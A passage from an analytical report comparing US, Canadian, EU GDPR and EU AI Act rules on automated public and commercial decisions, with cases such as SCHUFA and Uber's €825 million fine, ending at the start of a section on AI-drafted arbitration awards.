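- Complete an impact assessment that covers the purpose, data, costs and possible harm, and compares the expected benefits with the existing process.
- Monitor the system for declining performance and harmful effects.
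- Train the people who operate it.
- Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
- Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
- Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The impact assessment must be reviewed by someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official must sign the assessment. This makes a named person answerable for the decision, which the departments responsible for Robodebt avoided for years.

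None of the seven practices obliges an agency to tell a person that AI contributed to a decision or to explain the output. Someone with a right to appeal may therefore not know that AI played a part they might want to challenge. Other laws may require the agency to give reasons for the decision, but its letter can state a legal reason without mentioning the AI score behind it.

### Waivers, pilots and the chief AI officer

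Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the minimum practices in place. They must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply. Canada's directive has no equally direct instruction to switch a system off. It relies more on review and approval before launch, which cannot stop a system that deteriorates afterwards.

The duty to stop has several exceptions. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices, and the memorandum does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer has certified them, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable. An American agency could perhaps have run a pilot like Amsterdam's Smart Check under this exemption, whereas a Canadian one would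 have needed to complete a full assessment first. The Canadian rule seems better here, because an unnecessary investigation is just as burdensome for an applicant during a pilot.

The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary with the justification.

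These conditions are reasonable, but the official who applies them is also supposed to promote AI. Vought instructs agencies to appoint a chief AI officer to "champion" their AI goals, and the same officer oversees compliance and tracks which uses count as high-impact. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes a White House fact sheet that calls these officers "change agents and AI advocates". An officer whose success depends on how much AI the agency adopts has little incentive to refuse a waiver or shut down a popular system. Larger agencies must also have a governance board with lawyers and civil rights staff, but the chief AI officer is its vice-chair and can grant waivers without its vote.

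The memorandum requires agencies to publish only part of what outsiders would need to judge whether they met the April deadline. Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, along with compliance plans and summaries of waivers. The Defense Department does not have to list individual uses. Agencies must also keep their test results and impact assessments, but the memorandum does not require them to publish either, so someone reading an inventory may learn that an agency reported a test but not what the result was.

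### Who classifies a system and who checks

Canada sets out a sequence of steps for each system, while M-25-21 mainly sets deadlines for the whole agency. A Canadian project team consults lawyers, completes the questionnaire, tests the system, gets the peer review, completes the questionnaire again, publishes it and obtains approval. A US agency must have a chief AI officer within 60 days, a governance board within 90, a compliance plan within 180 and the minimum practices in place within a year. The Canadian sequence would be more useful to a team building its first system, but an agency that already runs dozens needs something like the American schedule, since it cannot send them all back to the concept stage.

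In Canada, the department calculates the impact level of its own system. An outside expert reviews systems at level II and above, and the 2024 draft extended this review to the questionnaire. The Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance and can ask for evidence. In the United States, agency officials decide whether a use is high-impact, and the chief AI officer can overrule them. To exclude a use that is on the list of presumed high-impact uses, officials must explain why in writing, and the agency must publish a summary. The Office of Management and Budget can request the details.

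The American list has an advantage over the Canadian score because it presumes that a benefits agency's eligibility model is high-impact, and the agency has to argue otherwise if it disagrees. A Canadian department can reach level II by answering dozens of small questions without ever stating that it considers the system's impact moderate. Canada's review is the better check, because its reviewers can come from universities or other organisations outside the department, while an American reviewer may work for the same agency head who wants the system.

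Neither framework gives citizens much that they can enforce. M-25-21 states that it creates no rights or obligations for the public. The Canadian directive is a Treasury Board instruction to departments, not a statute, and Button lists the lack of independent enforcement among its weaknesses. People in both countries can still ask a court to review the decision itself under ordinary administrative law. A Canadian is better placed to do this when the system is rated level II or above, because the department must explain a refusal and tell her how to challenge it. She is also more likely to learn about the system beforehand. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) cites the directive as an example of a duty to publish information about such systems.

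### Whether agencies should assess themselves

The case against self-assessment is that a department gains by scoring itself low, because a higher level means more work, more delay and approval from a more senior official. Even an honest team that has spent two years on a model will tend to think its effects are moderate and its safeguards good, and many of the questions let that opinion affect the answers. Amsterdam's developers were careful, but they still overlooked their model's bias against parents.

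One argument for having departments assess their own systems is that nobody else knows those systems well enough. An outside assessor would depend on the department for most of the facts, and would usually arrive after the team had made the important design choices. A questionnaire at the start of the project, when the plan can still change, can make the team ask who could lose money or wait longer. This is a good argument for having departments complete the assessment, but not for letting them make the final decision on the result.

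Another reply is that heavier duties delay services people need. Vought tells agencies to remove unnecessary requirements that hold back responsible adoption, and wants safeguards proportionate to the expected risk. In Canada, Button points to a projected federal deficit of C$78.3 billion and plans to cut roughly 40,000 public service jobs, which would leave fewer people to process applications by hand. Button also gives an example of automation that plainly helps. Since 2013, Service Canada, the federal benefits agency, has used tax data to identify older people who qualify for public pensions, and writes to them the month after they turn 64. Hans de Zwart proposed something similar for Amsterdam. Reviewing such a letter for months could cost some pensioners money and would protect hardly anyone.

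The pension letter is a good reason for having levels, but someone still has to check that each system is at the right one. The Federation of American Scientists considers risk assessments, inventories and ways to contest decisions especially important for public trust in government AI, and people will not have much trust in an assessment that only its author has checked. A central office could draw a random sample of assessments each year, including some at level I, score them again from the underlying documents and publish how often it reached a different level. This would rarely delay the pension letter, and it would give departments a reason to score the disability benefit model honestly.

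## European data protection law: when a score counts as a decision

Unlike the Canadian and American rules, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people enforceable rights against companies as well as public bodies when a computer makes an important decision about them. The idea behind its central rule, Article 22, dates back at least to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour solely by automated means (Rijo, *Explaining automated decision-making*, 2026). Article 22 covers simple programs as well as AI, so a similar law in Australia would probably have applied to many of the Robodebt notices.

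### What triggers Article 22

Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for her or "similarly significantly affects" her. The right therefore applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effect is legal or similarly significant. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The housing office's overnight refusal letter would also meet all three conditions. If a caseworker studied the file and reached her own conclusion, the decision would no longer be solely automated. Just signing whatever the system produced would not be enough. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review".

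An organisation may still automate such a decision in three situations:

- It needs the decision to enter into or perform a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must give the person at least the rights to have a human intervene, to state her view and to contest the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide the same three rights. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

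These rights help only after the decision, and Article 22 does not suspend the decision while someone reconsiders it. The housing applicant would go without her allowance in the meantime. Under Austria's new law, by contrast, an objection cancels the automated decision.

Article 22 is worded as a "right", but the CJEU reads it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. This matters because many people would not know to invoke it. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a survey in the Netherlands in which almost 40% of people were unaware that they could ask for a human to step in.

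### SCHUFA: two companies and no explanation

SCHUFA is a German company that tells lenders and other businesses how likely a consumer is to pay. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

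OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018 and lost in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score was itself an automated decision. The CJEU ruled in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) that the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

On the first condition, the court read "decision" broadly to include any act with a significant effect on a person, and found that calculating a probability can be such an act. The score clearly met the second condition because SCHUFA produced it automatically. On the third, the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

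The CJEU adopted this reading largely because the alternative would have left OQ unable to get an explanation of her score. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation, even though it knew how the score was calculated. The bank could have said that one of its employees made the decision, which would have taken the refusal outside Article 22. Even if Article 22 had applied, the bank could not have explained the score, because it had received only the result.

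The ruling means that an agency needs one of the three exceptions for every score that a customer relies on heavily. Germany's credit scoring statute might have supplied one, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it did, because the statute regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. Authorities and courts have since taken up similar cases. According to PPC Land, Austria's data protection authority found some automated credit indicators unlawful in September 2025, and a German court ordered SCHUFA two months later to explain individual scores. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

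### How much reliance is "strongly"?

The CJEU did not define "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' description of how lenders behave. That description made this case easy but helps little with a bank that follows the score 70% of the time. The judgment also refers to a score that plays a "determining role", which could be a stricter test. A score that makes up a third of a lender's formula might influence the result strongly without determining it.

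A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores does not prove that a bank relies strongly on the score. If a bank turns down 95 of 100 such applicants, and 60 of those 95 also earned too little for the loan, the score made the difference for at most 35 people. An investigator could find out more by comparing similar applicants just above and just below the bank's cut-off score, but a single applicant does not have the data to do this.

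The agency's legal duties depend on how its customers use its scores. It might send the same score to a bank that rejects almost everyone below 90 and to a landlord who also interviews applicants and calls their previous landlords. The score could count as a decision in the bank's case but only as information in the landlord's, and the agency may not know how either uses it. The safest course for the agency is to treat all its scores as decisions.

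A general rate of reliance can also obscure the cases in which a score mattered most. In Dane County, the judge often departed from the bail formula, yet the score made the difference in at least one close hearing. A lender that also often departed from a score might keep it outside Article 22 even though it determined the outcome of some applications.

### What explanation a person is owed

If Article 22 applies, the GDPR also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the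 law by not giving her meaningful information, or at least not properly explaining why it couldn't. The court enforcing that decision then asked the CJEU what the agency had to disclose.

According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment of 27 February 2025, the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that an agency could instead say how far different data would have changed the result.

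For the housing applicant, such an explanation might state that the office would have granted the allowance if her monthly income had been more than 60 euros lower, and list the payments it counted as income. She could then see that the office refused her because it had counted her friend's repayment of 90 euros. She could not learn this from the 60-euro figure alone.

Credit scores are harder to explain this way because they combine many factors. A higher income might make a large difference, but only when combined with a longer time at the same address. The agency can choose which variation to report, and a true statement such as "you would have passed if you were ten years older" gives the customer nothing to correct. Like Loomis, she also needs to see the formula to show that a factor counted too much.

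Agencies often want to protect their formulas as trade secrets. The CJEU held that an agency cannot withhold information simply by calling it a secret. The agency must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. In Loomis, by contrast, the Wisconsin judges ruled on COMPAS without seeing its weights.

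This procedure lets someone examine the formula on the customer's behalf, but it could be slow. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts disputes about when and how agencies should consult the authorities, and more work for those authorities. Few people will wait months to find out why they were refused a €10 phone contract. Once the principle is settled, though, a court can act quickly. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide the information.

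The duty to explain the logic is firm only where Article 22 applies, so an organisation can weaken it by having a person make the decision. The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation in some of those cases.

### The fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, imposed the largest penalty so far for breaking Article 22, fining Uber €824,990,000 for fully automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision. Uber's software deactivated a driver's account temporarily if it flagged possible fraud or if customers' ratings were too low, and permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

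The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The French regulator, CNIL, received the complaint in 2020 and passed it to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's notice *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these account deactivations. The deactivations affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money through Uber.

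Uber disputes part of this, telling Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The software could flag a driver for fraud when the driver seemed to take an unnecessary detour or to accept a trip without intending to complete it. Both can have innocent explanations, such as a closed road, that a person might discover by asking the driver.

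Records of who examined each account, and what they looked at, should help settle whether humans took part, but a name in a log may not be enough. In an earlier case about drivers Uber had dismissed, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the company's human reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. The appeal court also refused to let Uber withhold relevant explanations as trade secrets. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with that ruling.

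Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That would be about €6.5 million per driver, but the count of 126 covers only one of the five years and excludes all suspensions for suspected fraud. Regulators scale these fines to a company's turnover so that large companies notice them. This fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, and the limit is 4%.

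Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's notice of 8 October 2026 records no final court decision. The appeal could well change the outcome. PPC Land cites an analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR has been annulled by courts or is being challenged by companies. The drivers have waited six years since their complaint, and the fine does not compensate them. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

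### Britain, Brussels and California

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which reverse its default and took effect on 5 February 2026. Rijo explains that organisations may now automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, except where the decision involves sensitive data. A British lender therefore no longer has to show that it needs automation for the contract or that the customer explicitly agreed to it.

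The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, is a smaller move in the same direction. It would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automation is allowed. A company could then automate a decision even if a person could have made it. This would resolve a difficulty with the contract exception, since a phone company can hardly claim that it "needs" software to judge an application that an employee could read. PPC Land, which in August 2026 described the law as still unsettled, thinks the Uber case would have looked different under the proposed text. Uber could have argued more easily that its contracts with drivers required automation, but this would not have answered the finding that it told them too little.

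Other rules on automated decisions about workers are becoming stricter. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states are still turning into national law, explicitly limits automated deactivation, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). California's No Robo Bosses Act, signed in autumn 2026, bars employers from disciplining or dismissing workers by AI alone, according to Hale's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). The act covers a narrower set of decisions than Article 22 but raises the same difficulty, because the AI has not acted alone if a manager spends even a minute approving a list of dismissals. Separate Californian rules on automated decision-making technology will impose duties from January 2027.

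### Looser or tighter rules

Looser rules make the most sense for small, routine decisions. A company that earns €10 a month from a contract can't afford to have someone study every application. If the law requires human review, the company will probably hire someone to approve decisions without studying them. Green's review of oversight policies suggests that such a reviewer would catch few mistakes. If human review happened on request instead, the same staff time could go to disputed cases. Suspected fraud is another reason for flexibility, since passengers may lose money while a dishonest driver's account stays open. A platform may reasonably suspend the account first and have a person review the case within hours.

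Review on request works less well when a person depends on the decision for her income, because she has to know about the right and get by until someone answers. A permanent deactivation for low ratings is also rarely urgent, so a person can examine it before it takes effect. These reviews might take little time. If a reviewer spent an hour on each of the 126 drivers Uber says it deactivated in 2021, the work would take one employee a little over three weeks.

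Those who want tighter rules can also point to the word "solely" in Article 22, which lets a company avoid the article by adding a person to the process. One remedy is to define what that person must do. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance of March 2025 would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to exercise that authority when warranted. The standard is sensible, but an outsider would find it hard to check how carefully a reviewer read a file.

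Another remedy is to require an explanation whenever a score played a major part in a decision, whoever signed it. Companies could still dispute what counts as a major part, as they can with "strongly". But it is easier to establish from records which score a reviewer saw and how often she departed from it than to establish how carefully she considered each case. The SCHUFA ruling already provides part of this remedy, because the agency may have to explain its score even when a bank employee makes the final decision on the loan.

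## The EU AI Act: duties divided between provider and deployer

The bank that refused OQ a loan could not have explained her credit score, because another company had calculated it. The EU's AI Act, a regulation in force since 1 August 2024, addresses this kind of arrangement by dividing duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that help officials and judges make binding decisions. The EU postponed those duties in July 2026, a few days before they were due to start, so no public body has yet had to comply with all of them.

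### Which systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and four of its groups concern public authority:

- Benefits: evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them.
- Policing: assessing the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, judging the reliability of evidence, profiling suspects and using lie detectors.
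- Migration: examining applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, assessing the risk a traveller poses, and identifying people at borders.
- Justice: helping a judge research and interpret the facts and the law, and apply the law to the facts.

The Act's wording on benefits is on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the software company Hopsworks summarises the entries on policing. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by humans, so Robodebt's income averaging would not have counted as high-risk.

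A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it does not materially influence the decision. Article 6(3) gives four grounds for exemption: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The provider itself judges whether its system is exempt and must document its reasoning before selling it.

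The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these grounds. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, after the legal deadline of 2 February (datalawgy, 2026, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). The examples in the Commission's *Essential Services* would make a tool like Amsterdam's Smart Check high-risk, because flagging an application for investigation can delay or stop a payment. A chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular application is also high-risk, but one that only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt. A tool that summarises medical reports is also exempt, provided the caseworker must review the information before deciding.

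In the housing applicant's case, it is hard to separate listing facts from evaluating them. A model that outputs "refuse" is plainly high-risk. If the developer removed that output and sold a tool that only lists the income it finds in bank statements, the developer could call this a narrow procedural task. But the tool would still list the friend's 90 euros as income, and the caseworker would still arrive at 1,960 euros. Her duty to review the statements would help only if she did it carefully, and the evidence on human review gives little reason to expect that. Treating a payment as income is arguably an evaluation, which would make the tool high-risk. This question doesn't arise under Canada's directive, which covers such tools too.

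The same difficulty arises with asylum. According to the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a system that compares an asylum seeker's statements is exempt if it only highlights differences in wording, but high-risk if it labels them as credibility concerns. Tools that transcribe, translate or neutrally summarise interviews are also exempt. This may underestimate how much a translation can matter. If a woman says that soldiers took her brother and the tool translates this as "he left with them", her file may contain a contradiction she never uttered, and an officer who does not speak her language can't easily find the mistake. The Commission does close one loophole by treating a risk-scoring tool as high-risk when its modules work together, even if each module would be exempt on its own.

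A provider that relies on the exemption must still enter its system in an EU database. The original Act also required a short summary of the provider's reasons, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that requirement. An applicant or journalist can therefore learn from the database which ground the provider chose, but not why the provider thought it applied. National authorities can still request the full assessment.

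### One system from design to refusal

Suppose a company develops the full housing model and sells it to the housing office after the high-risk duties begin to apply. Article 9 requires the company, throughout the system's life, to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system against measures set in advance. Misreading a bank transfer is a foreseeable risk, so the company should find out how often it happens, but the Act does not set an acceptable error rate.

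Article 10 requires the company to use training and test data that are relevant, representative of the people the office will use the system on, and as free of errors as possible. Bank statements from salaried employees would be a poor sample if many applicants live on irregular pay and loans from friends. The company must also look for bias that could lead to discrimination. Amsterdam's developers needed nationality data to correct their model, and the omnibus allows providers and deployers to use more sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The omnibus does not require the housing office to look for bias itself.

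The company must also build the system to record events automatically while it runs (Article 12), and the office must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These logs may be of limited use to the applicant, because the Act does not require them to contain every fact behind each refusal, such as the transactions that add up to 1,960 euros, and an appeal can easily last more than six months.

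Before selling a system, the company does its own conformity assessment to check that the system meets all the requirements. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Among the uses in Annex III, outside assessors have a role only for biometric systems, as the European Union confirms in the omnibus. A developer of software for deciding benefits, asylum claims or court cases can therefore certify its own work. Canada at least requires an expert review from level II upwards.

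The company then registers the system in the EU database, and the office, as a public body, registers its own use of the system. The housing applicant could look up both entries, but an asylum seeker could not look up the entries for a system used in their case, because entries for policing and migration go into a section closed to the public.

The office's largest task before it starts using the system is the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. Public bodies must carry one out, and so must private organisations that provide public services such as housing or social care, as the European Commission's *Recital 96* explains. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.27* lists the contents: how the office will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do to their rights, how people will oversee it, and what the office will do if harm occurs. The developer could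 not answer most of these questions because only the office knows, for instance, that one caseworker will have to review 150 refusals a day. The office must report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but it does not need the authority's approval to go ahead.

The company that provides the system and the office that deploys it share responsibility for human oversight. Under Article 14, the company must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. The office must assign reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But nobody has to measure how many wrong refusals the reviewers catch, so the company could provide a good override button while the office gives its caseworker only three minutes per file.

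If the office has reason to believe that the system endangers people's rights, it must suspend its use and inform the company and the authority. The authority can order the company to correct or withdraw the system. The tribunal and the Ombudsman in Australia had no such power to stop a system. However, the Act has no procedure for reopening refusals that the system has already influenced and leaves this to national law.

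When the applicant receives her refusal, Article 86 entitles her to a clear and meaningful explanation from the office, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, points out that, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right applies even when a person made the decision based on the system's output. She could therefore learn about the 90 euros even though a caseworker had signed the letter.

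The office owes her this explanation, even though the company understands the model better. The company must supply instructions that help the office interpret the output, but if those instructions are vague, the office may be as unable to explain the refusal as OQ's bank was. If the company had classified its model as exempt, she would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

### How missing standards delayed the law

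The Act requires data that are "sufficiently representative" and an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to turn such phrases into procedures that engineers can follow. The standards are voluntary, but once the EU has published one in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. Without such a standard, each provider has to devise its own tests and persuade the authorities that they are good enough.

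The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, traces the delay. The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Member states were also slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Union gave both as reasons for the delay when it adopted the omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start.

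| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, and a duty to promote staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models, rules on supervision and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned |
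| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than planned |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The transparency duties that apply now cover chatbots and other AI that interacts directly with people, according to Reed Smith (2026). If the housing office answers questions with a chatbot, applicants must be able to tell that it is a machine. But the duty to tell them that a model helped assess their application does not start until December 2027.

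It is unclear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies yet. The omnibus postponed three sections of the Act, and Article 86 is in none of them, so the right formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. An applicant's lawyer could argue that Annex III already identifies the systems it covers, and the office's lawyer could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet. Until a court settles this, applicants can't rely on the right.

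Systems already on the market get more time. If the company launches its model before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the housing office can use it without the high-risk duties until August 2030. Under the same conditions, a bank's credit scoring model has no final deadline. Under the omnibus, selling a single copy before the cut-off protects later copies of the same design. A company could sell its model to one small town in November 2027 and keep selling it to others, and it would have a reason not to improve the model much.

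The delay makes some sense for providers. Without it, they would have had to guess what would satisfy authorities that did not yet exist. The delay is harder to justify for deployers. A housing office does not need a technical standard to work out whom a refusal may harm, give its reviewers enough time or tell applicants that it uses a model. Some deployer duties depend on documents from the provider, but the EU could have let the others start on time.

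Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the omnibus from the opposite side. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only bought time. The new dates are at least fixed, whereas the Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of standards. The duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless legislators postpone the start a second time. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

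### Who pays for a wrong refusal

A company that breaches the high-risk duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None of that money goes to the applicant. Each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so the housing office may face no fine.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive to make compensation easier to obtain. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. It would not have covered harm from a human decision for which the system had only provided advice. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

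The new Product Liability Directive did become law, and it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even if nobody was negligent. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that a defect existed or that it caused the harm. A court must also presume a defect when the product breaches mandatory safety rules designed to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's high-risk duties could probably count as such rules, but a claimant can hardly rely on a breach before those duties apply. The missing standards may therefore have weakened this directive as well.

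The directive usually does not cover a wrongly refused housing allowance, because it applies to death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not to purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. The applicant's loss of 240 euros a month is purely financial, so the company owes her nothing for it under the directive. She might have a claim if losing the money caused her a medically recognised psychological illness. If a defect in the model contributed to that illness, the company could not reduce what it owed by blaming the caseworker who signed the letter.

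She has to seek the lost allowance from the housing office under national law. A successful appeal should restore the payments, but it may not cover losses she suffered in the meantime, such as the cost of an eviction. To be compensated for those losses in Germany, she generally has to show that an official breached a duty intentionally or negligently. That could be difficult if the caseworker had followed her training and used a system with a CE mark. The applicant could then be left without compensation for a loss caused by a proven mistake.

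### The British committee and the developers' case

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses of Parliament, found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026) that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. These deployers often have less power and money, and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee's evidence, from ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions, included accounts of systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and of others that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

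The same problem can arise under EU law. If the housing office starts using a general-purpose chatbot to assess eligibility, Article 25 of the AI Act makes the office the provider of a high-risk system. It then has to manage the risks, test the system and certify it. The original developer must normally help with documents, known limitations and access for testing, and the omnibus introduced fines for failing to do so. But the developer owes none of this help if it has clearly specified, perhaps in its terms of use, that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A small housing office could then be responsible for a model that it cannot examine.

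The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. It called for an AI Bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses, risk-based rules for other uses, and strong sanctions for organisations that damage human rights. The government had two months to reply but made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Privacy International has since joined others in writing to the prime minister and the AI minister.

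Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that the committee questioned executives from Meta and Microsoft in February about accountability and other subjects, and that technology companies said they would welcome more consistent rules across countries.

The industry argues that deployers should be responsible because they control how a system is used. The same language model can be used to correct the spelling in a letter or to refuse someone an allowance, and its developer may never learn which. The housing office chooses the task, supplies the bank statements, decides whether letters go out overnight and sets the caseworker's workload. Dane County also decided how much risk justified cash bail. If developers had to pay for every bad use, they might charge public bodies much more or refuse to sell to them. A deployer that bore no liability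 would also have less reason to check what it bought.

This argument is convincing for choices that the deployer makes, but not for defects it cannot find. Wisconsin could have validated COMPAS on its own population sooner, but it could not have inspected the secret weights. In the housing example, the company can more easily discover that its model counts repayments as income, because it can test thousands of statements. It can also correct the model for every customer. The office is responsible if it knew about the problem and sent the letters anyway.

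The applicant should not have to establish whether the office or the developer was at fault. A law could require the office to compensate her first, because it made the decision and she already knows how to contact it. The law could then let the office recover the money from the developer if the model was defective. That right of recovery would have to override the terms of sale, or a large developer could exclude it in the contract.

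## Arbitration: an AI system that drafts the award

Parliament gave the housing office the power to decide the applicant's case, and she never agreed that the office or its software should do so. In arbitration, a private alternative to court, the parties grant that power themselves. They agree, usually in a contract and long before any dispute, that an arbitrator will settle their disagreements and that they will accept the decision, called an award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit that administers such cases, introduced an AI system that drafts awards for a human arbitrator to sign. Less than six months later, a court in Quebec annulled an award because the award relied on legal authorities that an AI tool had apparently invented.

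### Why an award binds

Unlike a court, an arbitrator has authority only over parties who agreed to arbitrate, and only on the terms they agreed. The law then holds them to that agreement by making the award very hard to challenge. The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) explains Quebec's rules. The parties cannot appeal an award. They can only ask a court to annul it, normally within three months, on a few grounds, which include an invalid agreement, a party who had no chance to present its case, an arbitrator who did not follow the agreed procedure, and a result contrary to public policy. The judge may not consider whether the arbitrator was right, so even a "legally tenuous" award stands.

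American law is similar. The law professor David Horton explains in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that courts can overturn an award only if the arbitrator exceeded the agreed powers, committed misconduct or was biased.

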